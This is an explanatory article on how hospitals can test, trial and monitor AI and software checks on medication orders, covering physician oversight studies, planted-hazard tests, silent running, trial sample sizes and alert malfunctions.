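#### Two opposite lessons

The dermatology study shows both the excessive trust in AI suggested by the trials with planted errors and the insufficient trust suggested by NOHARM. The physicians answered 70.8% of the questions correctly on their own and 82.6% after seeing the AI's answers. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right in about 87.5% of these decisions, so the physicians would have done better by accepting all its answers. But they would have reached 94% if they had always chosen correctly when they and the AI disagreed. They had useful knowledge that the AI lacked, but they couldn't reliably tell when to overrule it.

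A doctor's review can therefore make a set of mostly sound plans worse on average. Suppose an AI writes 100 plans, of which ten are wrong. A doctor who corrects a third of the wrong ones, roughly the best catch rate in the experiment with drafted messages, fixes about three. If she also spoils one in 20 of the 90 sound plans, she adds four or five new mistakes. Her review would reduce the number of wrong plans only if she spoiled fewer than 3.7% of the sound ones. If the AI improved until only two plans in 100 were wrong, that limit would fall to about 0.7%.

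The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but some do more harm than others. Stopping one fatal dose does more good than several needless blood tests do harm. A doctor's approval is therefore most useful for orders that could cause serious harm, and least useful when she spends her time rewriting sound plans for minor problems.

### An AI that drafts and a doctor who approves

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a system from Google that separates the two jobs. It uses a version of AMIE, Google's medical conversation system, with added restrictions, or guardrails:

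1. AMIE questions the patient by text chat. A second AI agent checks each reply and removes any diagnosis or treatment advice meant for that patient.
2. AMIE writes a note with the patient's history, its assessment and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. A physician later reads the note and the full conversation, edits them if necessary, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

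The researchers compared AMIE with two groups of clinicians who worked under the same restrictions. One group consisted of early-career physicians, and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. The reviewing physicians, who did not know whether an AI or a person had conducted the interview, accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Their review took about 40% less time than physicians in an earlier study had spent on full text consultations.

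The high acceptance rate doesn't show that the reviewers checked well. Independent physicians judged that the reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only 6.7% of scenarios (about four) and made them worse in 21.7% (about 13). AMIE's top diagnosis was already right in 81.7% of scenarios, which left limited room for improvement. The physicians also judged that the reviewers had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios. The reviewers did consistently correct details that AMIE had invented, though.

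The reviewers might have done better with training, which they didn't get, and with more options. In interviews, some said they wanted more flexible ways to escalate care and contact the patient. A doctor with one question about a heart tablet shouldn't have to choose between approving the plan and arranging another consultation.

Google then tested AMIE with real patients in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), it interviewed 100 adults before their urgent care appointments. A physician watched every chat live and never had to stop one for safety reasons. With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be about 3%. Live supervision takes up a physician for the whole chat, so it can't offer the time savings of a later review.

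The clinicians who saw the patients in the Boston study received AMIE's conversation and possible diagnoses but not its treatment plan, so the study didn't test approval of those plans. Raters who didn't know who wrote each plan found AMIE's about as safe as the clinicians' but less practical and less cost-effective. Google has since begun a nationwide randomised study of AI in virtual care, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) describe another project, an AI "co-clinician" that would work under a physician's authority.

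### The pharmacist as a second reader

Hospital pharmacists already act as second readers for drug orders, and they usually take no part in the doctor's decision. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only by catching cases that the first one misses, which makes the pharmacist's independence valuable.

Suppose a doctor misses two-thirds of an AI's errors and a pharmacist misses half. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 2/3 × 1/2, or one-third of the errors. If the pharmacist misses only errors that the doctor also misses, half get through. Their misses are more likely to overlap if both rely on the same AI summary. To stay independent, the pharmacist needs to see the original record, preferably before reading the AI's reasons.

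Some evidence suggests that pharmacists catch many prescribing errors. They probably helped to stop many of the mistaken high-dose orders in the Boston study of dose alerts. In a 1999 study by Lucian Leape and colleagues, a pharmacist joined the doctors' rounds in a Boston intensive care unit, and preventable harm from prescribing fell by 66%, from 10.4 to 3.5 events per 1,000 patient-days.

That pharmacist gave advice while the doctors were still deciding, so the result doesn't measure the value of a review after signing. It also came from a single unit. But it suggests that an expert can do more by joining the discussion early, when she can also propose a drug or test that nobody has ordered, although she loses some independence by taking part.

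### Withdrawing approval in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the system can renew drugs in that class on its own. The American Medical Association warned that using AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients.

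Prescription renewals are a sensible place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. They can still go wrong if something has changed, such as the patient's kidney function or other prescriptions.

A review of 250 renewals can rule out a high error rate but not a low one. If the doctors found no serious errors, the true rate could still be about 1.2%. That figure assumes they would notice every error. If they noticed only a third, the true rate could be about 3.6%, and a system that made a serious error in 1% of renewals would have a 43% chance of passing the review with no errors found. The test would be stronger if the doctors decided on each renewal before seeing the AI's decision.

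### What the rules require

A US law passed in 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration updated its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software can meet this condition even if clinicians don't do the review. Citations make an AI's answer easier to review, but the dermatology study suggests that they can also make a wrong answer harder to resist.

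The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about automation bias. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this duty would apply to high-risk AI in medical devices from August 2027, but amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay it to August 2028. Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan scored lower with flawed advice despite their training.

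## How can a check be tested before it affects patients?

If doctors don't reliably catch an AI's mistakes when they sign its orders, a hospital needs to know how many of those mistakes its other checks catch. It can learn much of this before any patient depends on them. It can first test a check on unsafe orders written for invented patients, then run it on past records, and finally run it on live orders without showing anyone the warnings. The data become more realistic at each stage, but it becomes harder to know which orders were really unsafe.

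### Planted unsafe orders

The best-known test with planted orders comes from the Leapfrog Group, a US non-profit that large employers and other buyers of health care founded to compare hospitals. Almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024 (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, 2026). Nearly all of the test's scenarios come from real cases in which a drug injured or killed a patient (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, 2020).

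Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Staff download profiles of 9 to 13 invented patients, with their ages, weights, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results. They have three hours to enter them in the hospital's record system or an exact copy of it.
2. A clinician who regularly prescribes there enters and signs the test orders and writes down each warning. If the hospital shows some staff fewer warnings than others, the test uses the lowest level of checking.
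3. The hospital submits the answers within a second three-hour limit and gets its score at once.

The score is the percentage of dangerous orders that produced the right warning, excluding any that can't be entered in the hospital's system. Interruptive alerts and passive prompts both count, and a suggestion to repeat the INR counts when warfarin is ordered with an interacting drug. A warning that goes only to the pharmacist does not count. The test also includes safe orders, and a hospital that reports warnings on too many of these gets no score and must wait 120 days to try again.

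Hospitals' systems catch a larger share of dangerous orders than they used to, but progress has been slow. The figures for 2009 and 2018 come from Classen and colleagues, those for 2013 from Healthcare Innovation's *Hospitals Increase CPOE Use, but Problems Still Exist*, and those for 2015 from HealthExec's *Leapfrog*. The latest estimate comes from Co and colleagues.

| Test year | Dangerous orders caught | Potentially fatal orders caught |
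|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 53.9% | – |
| 2013 | about 67% | about 83% |
| 2015 | 61% | 87% |
| 2018 | 65.6% | – |
| Recent years | about 75% | – |

Scores from different years are not strictly comparable, because many more hospitals joined over time and Leapfrog changed the content and scoring in 2020. Leapfrog has also dropped the allergy orders, which systems caught 98.4% of the time in 2018. Removing the easiest category would lower the average, so the improvement since then may be larger than it looks.

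Average scores also differed widely between types of error. In 2018, hospitals scored 85.6% on basic checks, such as those for allergies and drug pairs, but 46.1% on checks that need more information about the patient. They scored 33.2% on checks for drugs that were unsafe because of the patient's diagnosis.

A good score for a software product doesn't mean that a hospital using it is safe. Co and colleagues tested Medi-Span, a commercial drug database, with every alert switched on, and it scored 94%. Hospitals that used the same database averaged 65.7% in 2018, with individual scores from 24.2% to 100%. The brand of record system explained almost none of the variation, so the researchers attribute it mainly to how each hospital had set up the database. However, 94% is not a sensible target, because the score doesn't count the false alarms that the product would raise on ordinary orders with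 every alert on. Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span.

Leapfrog's own standard is much lower. According to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital has to enter at least 85% of its inpatient drug orders through the software and get warnings on at least 60% of the common, serious errors in the test, so it can pass even if its software misses two in five of those errors. Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports that the share of hospitals meeting the standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025.

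The test also measures whether a warning appears, not whether anyone would act on it. Leapfrog Group's *Summary of Changes to the 2026 Leapfrog Hospital Survey* (2026) reports that the group's expert panel found passive prompts had become less effective. Leapfrog plans to introduce new expectations for these prompts in 2027. Since 2026, it has also required hospitals to report any AI they use in managing medication, so that it can study how the AI affects their scores.

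#### Do the scores track harm?

Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study of 1,000 adult admissions at five community hospitals. Each five-point rise in the score was associated with a 43% lower rate of preventable harm from drugs (95% confidence interval 12% to 63%).

This is encouraging, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. If it held for larger differences, a 20-point rise would remove almost 90% of preventable harm (0.57⁴ is about 0.11), even though clinicians override most alerts. With only five hospitals, another difference between them, such as the number of ward pharmacists, could explain much of the link. The study also found no clear relationship when it counted errors that could have caused harm along with those that did.

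#### How many hazards to plant

Suppose a check misses 1% of unsafe orders. The chance that it catches any one planted order is 0.99, so the chance that it catches all of *n* different ones is 0.99ⁿ. For 100 orders this is 37%, so a perfect score on 100 would prove little. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the hospital needs a perfect score that a check with a 1% miss rate would achieve less than 5% of the time:

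0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n > log 0.05 ÷ log 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The hospital therefore needs to plant about 300 hazards, and the check must catch them all. If the check misses one, the hospital needs 473 hazards in total, with no other misses, to make the same claim. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 hazards with no misses.

When a check catches every hazard in a test, dividing 3 by the number of hazards gives a quick estimate of its highest plausible miss rate. In the first national round of the Leapfrog test, each adult hospital entered 50 orders, according to Leapfrog Group (2010). A hospital that caught all 50 could still have had a miss rate as high as about 6%. The model that reviewed NHS records flagged all 206 patients with problems, so its miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

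The calculation assumes that the hazards differ and resemble those that doctors create. If all 300 orders combined warfarin with ibuprofen, a coded rule would catch either all of them or none, and the hospital would learn no more than from a single order. To make the same claim about overdoses alone, the hospital would need about 300 planted overdoses.

A language-model checker needs a harder set of cases than Leapfrog's. Some should hide the crucial fact in a typed note, some should leave out an order that the patient needs, and some should include an order that looks dangerous but is right, such as trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient on warfarin who has pneumocystis pneumonia. The checker should also run each case several times. When Normand and colleagues ran their model ten times on each patient, only 27 of 190 patients got highly consistent scores. Ten runs of one case still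 count as one hazard in the calculation above.

### Replay on past records

Planted cases contain only the hazards their designers thought of, and hazards are far more frequent in them than in a normal day's work. Replaying last year's orders tests the check on the hospital's real mix. The software goes through the orders one by one and gives the check only what the record contained when the doctor signed. Otherwise, a check given an INR of 5 from three days later would seem much better at predicting bleeding than it could have been when the order was signed.

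Replaying past orders through the check gives a good estimate of how many warnings it would raise. Replay is much less useful for deciding which warnings are right, because the record rarely shows which orders were mistakes. A patient can bleed after a sensible order or escape harm after a reckless one. A doctor who stopped a drug a week later may have done so because it was unsafe or because the patient disliked it.

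Normand and colleagues found this problem in their NHS data. They had hoped to learn the right answers from past medication reviews, which staff had coded as either finding a problem or finding none. Patients' drugs were changed within three months after 30.8% of the reviews that found a problem and 30.2% of those that did not. The first figure should have been clearly higher if the codes were informative, so the researchers asked a clinician to judge each patient instead.

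To find the unsafe orders that a check missed, reviewers have to read a sample of the orders it passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose a check flags 500 of 10,000 past orders. Reviewers read 200 of the flagged orders and find 100 unsafe, which implies about 250 unsafe orders among the 500. They also read 200 of the 9,500 unflagged orders and find two unsafe, which implies 95 misses. Estimated sensitivity is then 250 ÷ (250 + 95), or 72%. If they had happened to find one unsafe unflagged order instead of two, the estimate would be 84%, and with three it would be 64%. Replay can therefore measure precision fairly well with a few hundred chart reviews, but measuring sensitivity takes many more.

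### Silent running

In a silent run, the check processes live orders and the software records its warnings without showing them to clinicians. Past records may include laboratory results and notes that staff filed hours after the event, but live records have half-finished sentences and gaps, such as home medicines that nobody has entered yet. A silent run shows whether the check still works on these incomplete records and whether its verdict arrives before the doctor signs the order.

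It can also show how much the check would add to existing safeguards. If a pharmacist already stops most of the flagged orders within an hour, the new check may save some phone calls but will prevent little harm. In the Boston study of dose alerts, for example, patients received the drug after only 12.6% of the inappropriate overrides.

The hospital should decide beforehand what to do if the silent check finds an order that could kill someone. In the 2025 study in Nairobi, for example, the silently running model issued several red alerts about a young adult who later died. A pharmacist who isn't treating the patient could read the most serious warnings promptly and phone the doctor if one is right. The run would then not be completely silent, but the hospital could still count the original order as a hazard that the check caught.

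A silent run will miss some faults because nobody is looking at the screen. In Nairobi, red alerts did not appear reliably in the first weeks after clinicians got the tool. A silent run would have logged those alerts as successes. A silent run also can't show whether clinicians would follow the advice, so the hospital needs a simulation in which clinicians, or the AI agent that wrote the order, receive the warning and respond.

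### What to report

Suppose a hospital has tested a check on 10,000 orders, of which 200 were unsafe. Twenty of those could have caused severe harm and 180 milder harm. Clinicians in a simulation then responded to the warnings, with these invented results:

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for severe harm | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Sensitivity for milder harm | 170 of 180 | 94% |
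| Precision | 180 of 300 alerts | 60% |
| Alerts per 100 orders | 300 alerts in 10,000 orders | 3 |
| Unsafe orders left after revision | 20 missed and 60 flagged but not corrected, out of 200 | 40% |
| Needed care wrongly blocked or delayed | 15 of 9,800 safe orders | 0.15% |

This check misses half of the orders that could cause severe harm, and 40% of all unsafe orders remain after everyone has responded to the alerts. A vendor could still truthfully advertise that it catches 90% of unsafe orders (180 of 200) with only three alerts per 100 orders, most of them correct, which would be excellent by the standards of older alerts. The check also delayed needed treatment for 15 patients and caught only ten severe hazards, so whether it does more good than harm depends on how urgently those patients needed treatment. Reviewers should therefore grade wrongly blocked care by severity too.

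Orders that are still unsafe after revision are the easiest to overlook, because they don't appear in a log of warnings. In the radiology simulation at Charité, a high-severity error remained in about a quarter of the episodes where the checks had justifiably blocked an order.

Precision and alerts per 100 orders should come from replay or silent running, because almost any check looks precise on a test set in which half the orders are dangerous.

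### Who decides the right answer

All of these measures except the number of alerts depend on somebody's judgment of which orders were unsafe. Having a single expert judge the orders takes the least work. Normand and colleagues used one clinician, partly because few people had permission to see the records, and this let them cover 277 patients in detail. But we can't tell from the study how often another clinician would have disagreed.

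The clinician had also seen the model's answers first, which can pull a grader's judgment towards them (anchoring). The researchers' comparison with repeated runs suggests that anchoring raised agreement by about eight percentage points. Other hospitals could estimate the effect the same way whenever a model's answers vary between runs.

Ideally, graders record their own verdicts before they see the system's. They may then miss real problems, as the senior pharmacist in the PharmGraph-Auditor study did, finding only 17 of 37 when working from memory. To catch these, the hospital can then show graders the system's answers, let them change their verdicts, and keep both versions. If the system's sensitivity is much higher against the revised verdicts, the result depends partly on graders having seen the system's answers.

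#### Panels

A panel shows where experts disagree. In the NOHARM benchmark by Wu and colleagues, three physicians rated each action. When the action was clearly appropriate or clearly inappropriate, their ratings fell within two points of one another 95.5% of the time. That is strong agreement, but the figure excludes actions in the middle of the scale, where disagreement is most likely.

The physicians rated a list of possible actions instead of one system's answer, which should reduce anchoring. Their ratings can also be reused for every new model, whereas a review of answers has to be repeated for each one. Wu and colleagues add that reviewing a sample of answers can miss rare but severe failures, which is another reason to plant hazards deliberately.

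#### Juries of language models

Panels are expensive, so some researchers have language models do the grading. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had a small model, Ministral-14B, answer 3,000 medical questions, mostly from exams. Five models then scored each of the 2,849 usable answers from 0 to 1 for seven kinds of harm, such as wrong information or loss of privacy. The software took the middle score for each kind of harm and labelled an answer "critical" if any middle score reached 0.4.

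The jury labelled 13.4% of the answers to one set of exam questions critical. No physician checked these labels, so the figure can't be taken as the share of unsafe answers. An answer could also be labelled critical on scores that meant minor concerns under the jurors' instructions, which described scores of up to 0.5 as acceptable.

Gemma3-27B, the strictest juror, gave scores about twice as high on average as Ministral-14B, the most lenient. Ministral had written all the answers and may have scored them more leniently for that reason, although the study can't prove this. Using the middle score limits the effect of one or two unusual jurors, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share. In one worked example, four of the five jurors gave a score of at least 0.5 for wrong information, mainly because the answer didn't discuss alternative diagnoses. The researchers acknowledge that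 this may have been a false alarm.

The models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones would probably judge better. But stronger models could still agree on a wrong judgment, and nobody would know without physicians' labels.

Language models seem better suited to comparing answers with a reference clinicians have already set. Normand and colleagues used a model this way, and its scores barely changed when it graded the same output again. A consistent grader can still be inaccurate, so physicians should still check a sample, including answers the model passed. A jury could help choose that sample by flagging the cases its members disagree on most.

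### Test cases that leak

A test loses its value if the system has already seen the answers. The text a language model learns from may include published test cases, and a company can also tune its product to a well-known test. Wu and colleagues therefore published some of their cases and kept the rest private.

They also tested whether comparing scores on the public and private cases could detect a leak. They gave one model the public cases and answers along with its instructions, and trained another on them directly. Both then scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the main evaluation showed such a gap, and their scores on the two sets were closely correlated, which is good evidence that these systems had not memorised the public answers. The comparison would not reveal a leak of the private cases, because that would raise scores on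 both sets.

Leapfrog makes memorising harder by generating a slightly different test for each hospital from a larger pool, according to Co and colleagues. But hospitals know the categories in advance and could prepare for those, which may explain some of the rise in scores.

A hospital can write its own test cases from recent incidents, change the details and keep them off the internet. It will need new cases regularly, because Classen and colleagues recommend testing at least once a year or after every upgrade, and a language-model checker can change whenever its supplier replaces the underlying model. If staff use the failures from one round to rewrite the model's instructions, they can no longer use those cases to test how it handles hazards it hasn't seen, so they will need new ones for the next round.

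## How can its effect on patients be measured?

A check can fail to help patients even if it catches every planted hazard and runs silently for months without a fault. A trial can show whether it helps them, but the result depends partly on whom the researchers randomise and what they measure.

### Patients, clinicians or clinics

The simplest choice is to randomise patients, as Wilson's 2021 trial of kidney injury alerts did. But a doctor who sees the alert for one patient may use what she learned on the next, whose alert is hidden. Suppose doctors write unsafe orders for 10% of patients when there are no alerts. In a hypothetical trial, the rate falls to 6% for patients whose alerts appear and to 8% for the others, because the doctors have learned from the alerts they saw. Comparing the two groups would show a gain of two percentage points, although the true gain over having no alerts is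 four.

To avoid this, Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinical officers rather than patients in the AI Consult trial, but officers from both groups worked in the same clinics and could talk to one another. The researchers considered the risk low because officers see patients alone and only the tool group's logins opened AI Consult. However, a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the other group access, which led to 45 recorded violations. In another 306 consultations, the patient saw officers from both groups, and the researchers excluded these visits. Any remaining influence of the tool on the other group would make the groups more alike and could hide a benefit or a harm.

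Shao and colleagues limited their Indian experiment to doctors who work alone, so that doctors could not pass on what they had learned from the prompts to colleagues. About 91% of the clinics on that platform have a single doctor, so the result should apply to most of its users. It is weaker evidence about hospital wards, where a team discusses each patient.

Randomising whole clinics keeps colleagues in the same group, but it leaves few units to compare. With 16 clinics, as at Penda, each group would have eight, and a couple of unusually busy or well-run clinics could distort the result.

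### What to count

| Outcome | What a difference can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in notes | Clinicians recorded a better plan | Fuller notes can look like better care |
| Orders changed | The check altered decisions | The change may have been wrong, or the clinician may have re-entered the order later |
| Adverse drug events | Drugs injured fewer patients | Reviewers have to judge the cause, and closer monitoring finds more events |
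| Treatment failure | More patients recovered as expected | Many failures have nothing to do with the clinician's decisions |
| Death | The check saved lives | Deaths are too rare in most clinics for a trial of ordinary size |

Counting adverse drug events could make a good check look harmful if the check leads to more testing. For example, if a prompt leads doctors to order more INR tests for patients on warfarin, they will find high INRs that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Researchers can avoid this by counting bleeds instead, or by testing the groups with and without the prompt on the same schedule.

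Treatment failure has a different weakness, because it combines events of very different importance. In the AI Consult trial, a return visit for an unresolved cough counted as much as a death. Only 31 patients died or went into hospital, so most of the 196 failures were milder.

A statistically significant difference in what clinicians did can still be hard to interpret. Officers with AI Consult classed 50% of the relevant patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% for officers without it. Officers with the tool may have missed people at risk, but Agweyu and colleagues suggest that it helped them recognise patients who already had diabetes and so no longer belonged in the at-risk group. The difference could also be due to chance, since the trial compared many secondary outcomes without adjusting for their number.

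#### Harm from the check itself

A trial should also count the harm the check causes. For a check that can block orders, the most useful measure is the time from the clinician's first attempt to order an urgent drug until the patient receives it. A log of overrides would not include the patients in Philadelphia whose doctors never phoned for an exception. Researchers also need to decide in advance how much delay would justify stopping the trial. In the AI Consult trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping. The team set no formal stopping rule for efficacy because officers could ignore the tool's advice.

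Added tests are harder to classify as benefit or harm. In *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, Simona, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) report that clinicians responded to alerts about a long QT interval by monitoring patients but rarely changed their treatment. Extra heart tracings are worthwhile if they reassure doctors about a drug the patient needs, or if a few reveal a danger. Otherwise they take up time and may lead to further tests. A trial should therefore record how many tests were done, what they found and what clinicians did next.

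Even short delays matter. A check that added one minute to each of Penda's 1,000 or more daily visits would take nearly 17 hours of officers' time a day.

### How many patients

Suppose researchers want to know whether a check lowers treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.6%, which would spare four patients in every 1,000. They want 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. They also want no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, the number of patients needed in each arm is

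n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0157) ÷ 0.004² ≈ 17,300.

Halving the difference between the failure rates roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. If clinicians in the control group picked up a quarter of the benefit from their colleagues, their failure rate would be 1.9% instead of 2.0%, and the trial would need about 30,000 patients per arm.

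The formula also assumes that patients' results are independent. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, because some clinicians are more careful or see sicker people. Researchers measure this similarity with the intracluster correlation, which is 0 if the clinician makes no difference and 1 if all of a clinician's patients have the same result. With 90 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01, the sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

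1 + (90 − 1) × 0.01 = 1.89, and 17,300 × 1.89 ≈ 32,700 per arm.

That is about 65,400 patients in total and 363 clinicians in each arm. The AI Consult trial had 52 officers in one arm and 51 in the other.

Following more patients per officer would not have solved the problem. With *k* clinicians who each see *m* patients, an arm gives as much information as

k × m ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × 0.01]

independent patients. As *m* grows, this approaches k ÷ 0.01, which for 52 officers is 5,200. The arm needs 17,300, so 52 officers could never supply enough information, however long the trial ran. Eight clinics per arm with the same correlation could never supply more than the equivalent of 800 patients. Researchers can recover some precision by recording each clinician's results before the trial, as Shao and colleagues did for three months.

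The AI Consult trial could be much smaller because its designers aimed to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. They assumed a design effect of 1.5 and expected to lose touch with 10% of patients, so they set a target of 9,000 patients.

#### Rarer outcomes

Hospital admissions and deaths matter more than most treatment failures, but a trial needs even more patients to measure them. After the AI Consult trial's safety board first met, the trial's non-profit sponsor, PATH, hired two independent academics to calculate how much larger the trial would have to be to measure serious events too. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference could take more than 100,000 patients, and that the team decided not to extend the trial.

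The formula above gives a similar figure. About 0.4% of patients without the tool died or went into hospital. To detect a fall to 0.3%, a trial would need about 55,000 patients per arm, or 110,000 in total, before allowing for clustering. A trial in a hospital where serious events are more common could use fewer patients.

### Why "no difference" doesn't mean "safe"

In the AI Consult trial, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or were hospitalized. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could plausibly do anything from cutting the odds of these events by 70% to almost doubling them. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the lack of a difference is not evidence that the two kinds of care are equally safe.

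A non-inferiority trial is designed for this question. Before it starts, the researchers set a margin, the largest increase in harm they would accept. They conclude that the check is "non-inferior" only if the whole confidence interval for the increase in harm lies below that margin. A small trial with a wide interval therefore doesn't count as evidence that the check is safe.

Suppose treatment usually fails in 2.0% of patients and the researchers would accept no more than 2.5%. If the check makes no difference, they need about 12,300 patients per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rate of 2.5%. For serious events with a usual rate of 0.4% and a limit of 0.5%, they need about 62,500 per arm. Both figures again leave out clustering.

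In the AI Consult trial, the upper limit of the estimate for treatment failure was one more failure per 1,000 patients. This is reassuring, because it would have comfortably met a margin of five more failures per 1,000. But the team had not set a margin, and researchers who choose one after seeing the results can pick one that the results satisfy.

Non-inferiority trials can also miss harm. When clinicians ignore a check, or when control clinicians learn from it, the groups become more alike. In an ordinary trial this makes a real benefit harder to find, but in a non-inferiority trial it makes a harmful check more likely to pass. A harmful check would look safe if nobody read it, so researchers need to report how often clinicians saw the advice and followed it.

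### Other ways to randomise

In a stepped-wedge trial, every unit begins without the check and switches it on at a randomly chosen time. A small one might look like this:

| Unit | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Off | On | On | On |
| B | Off | Off | On | On |
| C | Off | Off | Off | On |

This design suits a hospital group that intends to introduce the check everywhere but can't train all its staff at once. Its main weakness is that most of the months with the check in use come late in the trial. If infections fall in spring or a new guideline appears in month 5, the check could appear to have caused the resulting improvement unless the analysis adjusts for time. If the underlying model is updated in month 5, the trial will have tested two different checks.

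*The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) sets out the plan for the Dutch trial that limited interaction alerts in intensive care to high-risk drug combinations. The 9,887 patients later included in the trial received an average of 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with the tailored alerts and 35.6 without them, a reduction of 26%. After adjustment for differences between the units and between their patients, the reduction was 12%, so a simple comparison of results with and without the tailored alerts would have made the benefit look more than twice as large.

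Software can also randomise when an alert is triggered, showing some alerts and recording others silently. Researchers at one large health system used a variant of this in a pilot trial of alerts about direct oral anticoagulants, a newer group of blood thinners. The software assigned prescribers to a group when one of their orders triggered an alert, so the trial enrolled only prescribers whom the alert could affect.

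A trial can need far fewer patients if it includes only those who trigger the alert. If an alert concerns one patient in ten, its average effect across all patients is only a tenth as large. A trial that includes everyone then needs roughly 100 times as many people to detect the effect, but has only ten times as many to recruit. However, if the software randomises each alert separately, the same doctor will see some alerts and not others, and can apply what they learned from the alerts they saw to patients whose alerts were withheld. This kind of trial is therefore best for comparing two wordings of an alert, or for measuring outcomes that follow within minutes, such as whether the doctor changes the order.

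### Alerts that stop working

A trial measures only how a check worked during the trial. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four alert failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital. They used the number of alerts before and after each failure to estimate how many there should have been during it, allowing for weekends and long-term growth.

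| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug | The drug's internal code changed, but the rule kept the old one | 9,774 missed alerts over more than three years | A researcher happened to demonstrate the alert, and it did not appear |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions about sex and smoking, apparently by accident | 176,708 missed alerts over 850 days | Researchers graphed all 201 active alerts |
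| Reminders of all kinds | A software upgrade that should have changed nothing | 859,182 extra alerts within days | Many users complained at once |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart disease | An outside drug-classification service failed after a restart | 69,592 extra alerts over 19 days | Users complained |

One patient can trigger the same alert many times, so these numbers are much larger than the number of people affected. The study also doesn't show whether any patient came to harm.

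The amiodarone failure was especially hard to see. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. The rule applied only after a year of treatment, so the number of alerts did not visibly change during the first year. It then fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. The lead alert stopped completely, but nobody seems to have investigated until after it was working again.

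These failures happen at other hospitals too. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. All but two had experienced a malfunction, and 19 had at least one a year. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The officers volunteered through a mailing list, so those who had experienced malfunctions may have been more likely to reply.

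*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, by Wright, Ai and colleagues, covers a larger collection of 68 failures from 14 US sites. In 33 of them the alert appeared when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to appear when it should. Users discovered 37 of the failures, and reviews of how often alerts appeared uncovered 17. Since users notice an unwanted alert more readily than a missing one, silent failures are probably more common than these figures suggest. At one hospital, an outside service that checked whether scans were appropriate sent no results for four days, so an alert that normally appeared more than 1,000 times a day stopped appearing. Nobody complained, and the failure was found by automated monitoring.

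### Monitoring after launch

The simplest protection is to count how often each alert fires every day and investigate sudden changes in either direction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* found that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Three of the 11 had recently started firing much more often. Clinicians overrode those three 95.3% of the time and the eight stable ones 95.0% of the time, so override rates alone would not have revealed the increase.

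One of the three alerts warned staff that a patient lacked the right infection precautions. A technical team found no fault in its logic. The increase began around the time the hospital stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, so the policy change apparently made the alert much more intrusive even though its rule had not changed.

A gradual failure like the one with amiodarone needs a different test. A hospital can keep invented patients in the live system and place a daily order for each to confirm that the expected warning appears. This would have caught the silent scan service within a day. But an invented patient who had started amiodarone before the code changed would have kept the old code, and the warning would still have appeared, so staff need to create new patients regularly. Some of the sites that Wright, Ai and colleagues studied don't allow tests in the live system.

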